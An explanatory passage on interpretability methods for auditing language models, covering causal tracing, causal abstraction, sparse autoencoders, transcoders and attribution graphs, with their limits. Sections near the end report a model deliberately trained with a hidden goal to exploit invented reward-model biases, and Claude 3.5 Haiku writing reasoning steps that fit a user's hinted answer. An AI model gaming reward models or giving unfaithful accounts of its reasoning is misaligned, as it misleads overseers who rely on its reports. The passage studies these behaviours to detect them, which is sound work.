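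Some audits take less work than these counts suggest. To measure the total effect of a change, an auditor only has to run the network again, however many routes there are. The number of routes matters when the auditor wants to know which ones carried the effect, though many may carry almost none of it. The number of combinations also matters when searching for backups. A network with 28 layers has 378 pairs of layers to disable and 3,276 groups of three, so an auditor needs some way to choose which to test.

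### Locating a fact and editing it

With causal tracing, Meng and colleagues found that the middle layers were especially important at the last token of the subject, "le" in the Space Needle prompt. The relevant parts were the MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately. They then built ROME, which replaces a stored fact by slightly changing the weights of one MLP block. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which they took as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

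Hase and colleagues checked whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. If an edit works best where the fact is stored, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

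The average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation may reflect failures there, which would leave little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures of success, another model, another dataset and other editing methods. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was therefore left to explain, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with the same kind of noise as in causal tracing, which is of little practical use.

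Both papers can be right about their data. Averaged over many facts, tracing effects can be largest and edits most successful in the early and middle layers, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that editing methods normally change. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information accumulated at others, though they leave this to future work.

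A developer who repairs an error by editing one layer has shown that the layer can control the answer, but not that the error came from there. In the linear regression's chain of weights, where w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3.29, an auditor can correct the slope from about 1.64 to 1 by lowering either w₂ to 2 or w₁ to 0.304. Neither edit shows which weight the mistyped record changed more during training. A longer chain has more places to make the same correction.

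### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious test that checks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should end with "Juana". An algorithm could complete such text by recording in one internal variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputting the other name.

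To test whether a network does this, an investigator takes the Juana sentence and another in which the first person is the giver. In the algorithm, replacing the variable with its value from the other sentence changes the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". The investigator then makes the corresponding replacement inside the network. Since the variable may not correspond to individual units, the investigator uses a reversible mapping φ to convert the activations h into new coordinates:

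1. Compute φ(h) for both sentences.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the other sentence.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize this accuracy. Researchers usually choose a rotation for φ, assuming that the network stores the variable along straight directions.

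Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on φ, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

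Roughly, if each set of activations identifies its input, a flexible enough mapping φ can act as a lookup table, sending every replacement to activations that produce the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

In experiments, a flexible non-linear mapping reached close to 100% accuracy on the names task even for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. In a small three-layer network, rotations found the algorithm's variables much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while a non-linear mapping found them equally well in all three. A drop in accuracy at deeper layers may therefore show only that the variable no longer lies along straight directions.

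The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but that mapping may not work on new cases. In Sutter and colleagues' tests of the names task, accuracy was low for names that weren't in the mapping's training data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, as is repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights. Testing on new names is not conclusive, though, because the mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names.

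*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that every network implements every algorithm if any mapping between them is allowed. It suggests limiting the mappings or adding an account of what it means for a network to represent something. It also notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, which makes it more reasonable to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues interpret the wider evidence differently, citing several studies as strong evidence of non-linear encoding.

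Linear mappings can also mislead, as the inert gender unit shows. In a model with state (g, n), let g be the inert unit and let n control the verb, giving "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" has state (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has state (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is". The states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal halfway between g and n is (1, 1). Replacing the man's value along this diagonal with the woman's therefore changes the man's state to (0, 0.5) and the verb to "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender. Changing g alone would not have changed the verb.

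*Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found false links of this kind in pretrained language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Makelov and colleagues had warned that replacing part of an activation can switch on directions that are inactive in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't necessarily a problem. The gender example is harder to dismiss because it links two unrelated properties and the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb.

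*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even perfect agreement under corresponding interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires a stricter test that assigns each one a separate part of the network. An auditor who has found agreement should also change the proposed signal without moving the activations along any other direction known to control the output. If the effect disappears, as it does when only g changes, the mapping probably created the link.

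## Reading the internal steps of deep networks: methods and their limits

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test an algorithm only after someone has proposed one. For a very small language model, they can read the algorithm from the weights. For larger models, they train a second, more readable model to imitate the first, trace the steps in the imitation, and check some of them in the original. These traces have explained particular mistakes, but they omit much of the calculation and become less accurate over many layers.

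### What each added layer does to a full reading

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how some very simple transformers predict text. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, normally alternate attention layers with MLP blocks, but the ones in this study had no MLP blocks.

With no layers at all, the model turns the present token into an embedding, and the embedding directly into a score for every possible next token:

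T = W_U W_E

W_E is the table of embeddings, and W_U is the table that converts them into scores. Their product has one number for each pair of tokens. The model uses only the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". An auditor can trace a wrong prediction to a single entry in a table.

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head looks back from the present token to earlier ones and copies information forward. The scores of a one-layer model are the word-pair table plus one term for each head. Every head's term links an earlier token a, the present token b and a possible next token c. In "keep … in mind", for example, a is "keep", b is "in" and c is "mind". The head's effect on the score is roughly the product of two tables,

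f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

where f₁ is how strongly the head attends to a from b, and f₂ is how much a then raises the score of c.

This formula makes certain errors unavoidable. If a head raises the scores of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because f₂ doesn't depend on whether the present token is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. They compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression. The algorithm is fully understood, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table f₂ for a single head has 2.5 billion entries.

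In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written. Suppose the text is "fig owl tin fig". A first-layer head adds a note to each position, recording which token came before it:

| Position | Token | Note from the first layer | Does the note match the present token, "fig"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fig | none | no |
| 2 | owl | after "fig" | yes |
| 3 | tin | after "owl" | no |
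| 4 | fig | after "tin" | no |

At position 4, a second-layer head attends to position 2, where the note matches the current token. It copies the token there, which raises the score of "owl". An induction head continues a repeated pattern in this way. A one-layer model has no such notes. Its heads could match the second "fig" to the first, but copying from there would only predict "fig" again. They could pick out "owl" only if "owl" often followed "fig" in the training text. Elhage and colleagues tested the induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where such statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

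An auditor can't work out this algorithm from the induction head's weights alone, because the head uses information written by another head. The routes also multiply with each layer. With 12 heads per layer and fixed attention patterns, there are 13 routes through one layer, 169 through two and 2,197 through three. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, however, the routes that pass through two heads in turn had little effect, and only one first-layer head did much to change where the second-layer heads attended. The model therefore relied on few of the extra routes, but an auditor would still have to rule out the rest.

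### Why single units mix meanings

Nobody can yet read a full-size model this way. GPT-3 has 96 layers. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting them. The units in these blocks often respond to several unrelated things.

The usual explanation for units with no single meaning is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units. A made-up network with two units can hold three features if each has its own direction: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero. If only A is active, the readings for A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0. If B and C are active together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and B and C each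 read 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together. But the first unit changes with all three features, so an auditor who studied it alone would find no single meaning.

Depth adds to the crowding because all layers of a transformer write their results into one shared list of activations. Each MLP block typically has four times as many units as this list has entries, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the units that have written to it outnumber its entries by about 100 to 1.

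A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the separate features. It has one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the list of activations x, and researchers train it to reproduce x while keeping most of its hidden units at zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z + b′

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active units, and λ sets the balance between them. For each input, the autoencoder gives a short list z of active features and their strengths. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

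An autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computes them. A transcoder imitates a step of the calculation instead, by predicting an MLP block's output from its input, again with few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

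ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_{k→ℓ} a_k, for all layers k up to ℓ

Here a_k is the list of active features at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, trained such transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features and about 88 active per token. For Haiku it was 21.7%, even with 30 million features and about 235 active per token.

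### Attribution graphs, step by step

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They replace the model's MLP blocks with the transcoder. On its own, the best of these replacement models for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original found easy or got wrong.)
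2. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the transcoder's error at every block. They then freeze the attention patterns, along with the factors that rescale the activations, and add the errors back as fixed terms. For this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the original's output.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later one, which is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection. Freezing has made these connections linear, so a feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it.
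4. They remove features and connections with little influence on the output. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to trace a mistake by Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper.

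According to the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever the model responds to a user. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar names and answerable questions, suppress them. Karpathy's name activated several "known answer" features, though more weakly than the basketball player Michael Jordan's did in another prompt. The model therefore seems to have treated the question as answerable because the name was familiar. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to name a paper.

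This is good evidence that these features can determine whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that they account for the original mistake, because experiments on this mechanism generally needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take that as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The trace explains why the model answered at all, but not why it chose that paper or which training text made Karpathy's name familiar.

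"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Its examples all come from these successes, and it describes even these as capturing only a small fraction of what the model did.

### What the graphs leave out

An error term has no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In a graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, about 39% of the influence on the output began at error terms. The share can be much higher for strange inputs, which are often the ones an auditor wants to explain. The team gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, and the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

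Frozen attention hides a different part of the calculation. Consider the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of the later one, but not why the model attended to that word. It leaves out the match between the two uses of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works. Elhage and colleagues could explain this step in a two-layer model, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their own method is a step backwards in this respect. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and add the result to the graphs.

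The graphs also show only active features, but a feature's absence can matter just as much. In the Karpathy case, the "can't answer" features mattered because they were too weak. Comparing questions about a known person with questions about an unknown one had revealed these features, but this method works only if an auditor has some idea of what to compare.

The imitation becomes less accurate as a cause and its effect get further apart in the network. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the imitation and compared the results. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers, the differences grew considerably, especially in the size of the effects. This comparison varies the distance within a single model, so differences in model size can't explain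 the loss of accuracy. However, the errors come from the imitation, and a better one might reduce them.

The method's developers treat the graphs as hypotheses to test on the original model. When they switched off one feature and measured the effect on another, the results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. Some of their other checks are less demanding. They usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their way of intervening also guarantees some of the agreement on features in the layers they change, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output. The website Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations, so support for the method no longer comes from just one company.

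### Features found in random networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by giving the network random weights, and the same test works for autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

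To score each feature, a language model described the texts that activate it, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, features from networks with random weights scored about as well as those from trained networks. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise.

A random network can get good scores without having learned anything because it still responds consistently to each token, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, this variety increased from the early layers to the later ones, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens throughout. The usual score therefore misses the more abstract features of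 the later layers, which are the main reason for studying a deep network.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They don't conclude that autoencoder features are meaningless. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in their smallest models. They also cite an earlier study in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and another in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

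Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on data whose true features were known. They generated the data by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as features do in real models, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions. The reconstructions still accounted for 71% of the variance, so a low reconstruction error does not prove that the features are right. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%, compared with 99.9% when all directions were equally common. Rare features were the hardest to recover, which is a problem for auditing rare errors.

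The team then compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones on the activations of real language models:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences show that these tests can't establish whether an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But the partly random versions could still learn a lot. In one of them, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It could therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which gives a direction of length 1 a learned component of up to 0.6. That is a large adjustment in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly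 always close to perpendicular.

Both papers tested autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, so their numbers don't apply directly to attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders did better on every measure than a simple baseline, which used the model's own units with weak activations set to zero. It would also be useful to compare the transcoders with a random copy of the network.

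### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even with perfectly readable units, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour. As a made-up example, take a network with two inputs of 0 or 1 that has to detect whether they differ. It has one hidden layer with four units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The score is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄, and the network outputs "different" if it is at least 0.5. The score is 2 for different inputs and 0 for equal ones. Deleting h₃ and h₄ changes these scores to 1 and 0, so every output stays the same. Deleting h₁ and h₂ instead has the same effect.

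There are therefore two smallest circuits that reproduce the answers, and they share no units. One checks whether either input is larger than the other, and the second checks whether the inputs add up to 1. Which one an investigator reports depends only on where the search began. The investigator could detect both by using the score, since removing either circuit halves it. All four units are in the same layer, so even a shallow network can have this ambiguity.

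The circuit that researchers find can also depend on which imitation of the model they use. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. In another comparison, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with separate transcoders. The cross-layer graph is much easier to read, but the features for Copenhagen and Denmark may strengthen each other from layer to layer in the original model, which this graph would hide.

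### From an internal feature back to the training data

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, and linked a fault in the model to its training data. That data included documents about an invented study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models favour odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes or following a poem with a verse about the poem. The language model picked up many of these habits, including some that its developers had never directly trained it to show.

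A transcoder feature turned out to represent the study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the study or its claims came up. It was also active in all 100 short conversations that the team tried, whatever their subject, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format. In one example, suppressing this feature and a few related ones cut the probability of adding the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model was never directly trained to write such verses, so this result connects the habit to the documents.

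In the graph for chocolate, by contrast, most of the influence came through recipe features that bypassed the invented study, which makes sense because the developers had directly trained the model to add chocolate. The graphs could therefore distinguish between habits learned mainly from documents and habits learned mainly through direct training.

The main weakness of this case as a model for audits is that the researchers knew about the invented study from the start. They had also trained the transcoder on text that included it. An auditor without that text might have trained a transcoder that had no feature for the study. Even with the feature, the auditor would need a second method, such as Mechanistic Data Attribution, to find the particular documents behind it.

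Lindsey and colleagues' broader suggestion about how models learn to refuse harmful requests calls for similar caution. They found very few refusal features when they trained transcoders only on general text, and suggest that a model first learns about separate kinds of harm, which later training connects to a general refusal. That may be right, but a transcoder can learn only features that are active in its own training data, and general text probably contains few refusals.

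### Written reasoning and the limit set by layers

The number of layers limits how many steps a transformer can carry out in sequence before it writes the next token, however long the prompt is. This is because an attention layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, at the current position or earlier ones. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so the calculation can continue through all the layers again. An 18-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning can therefore pass through up to 1,800 layers in sequence.

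Even simple arithmetic takes more than one step. Suppose a unit adds up separate evidence from two numbers and switches on if the total is above zero. Its totals must satisfy

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides add the same four pieces of evidence. If the unit is on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the unit must also be on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single unit of this kind can recognise exactly the pairs that sum to 5. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses intermediate features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which then activate features for sums ending in 5.

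A calculation that needs more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through the written text, so written reasoning is a partial record of how the model reached its answer. Shorter calculations don't have to appear in it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps. Its graph included features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

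Written steps can also misrepresent how the model got its answer. In one prompt, Haiku had to calculate the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. Another prompt required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly, and the user suggested a final answer of 4. The next written step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the user's suggestion was changed, the model changed its written steps to fit, whereas in the square-root problem it kept to the correct answer.

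An auditor can run that last test without an attribution graph, because changing the hint and comparing the reasoning requires no access to the model's internals. The graph adds evidence of how the hint affected the calculation, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint, because that depends on attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. The researchers also chose these examples with a clear idea of what they might find, which an auditor reading unfamiliar reasoning won't usually have.

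Other methods try to read the unwritten steps directly. The logit lens, which Elhage and colleagues discuss, applies the model's final output table to activations from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures the average effect of internal activations on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts. (A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which one set of numbers changes with another.) The lens identifies concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model can hold these concepts deliberately, use them as intermediate steps in silent reasoning and pass them on to many other calculations.

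In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that these representations occur in a band of intermediate layers. They wrote it in discussion with one of the original paper's researchers while the work was still changing, so it isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

The lens could show an auditor a step that the written reasoning omits, but it may miss some kinds of error. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the paper draws on a theory of the brain in which most processing is automatic and cannot be reported. If language models are similar, a mistake could arise in automatic processing and never appear among the concepts that the lens identifies. Averaging can also hide an effect. If an activation raises a word's score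 in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it may have caused the error under investigation.
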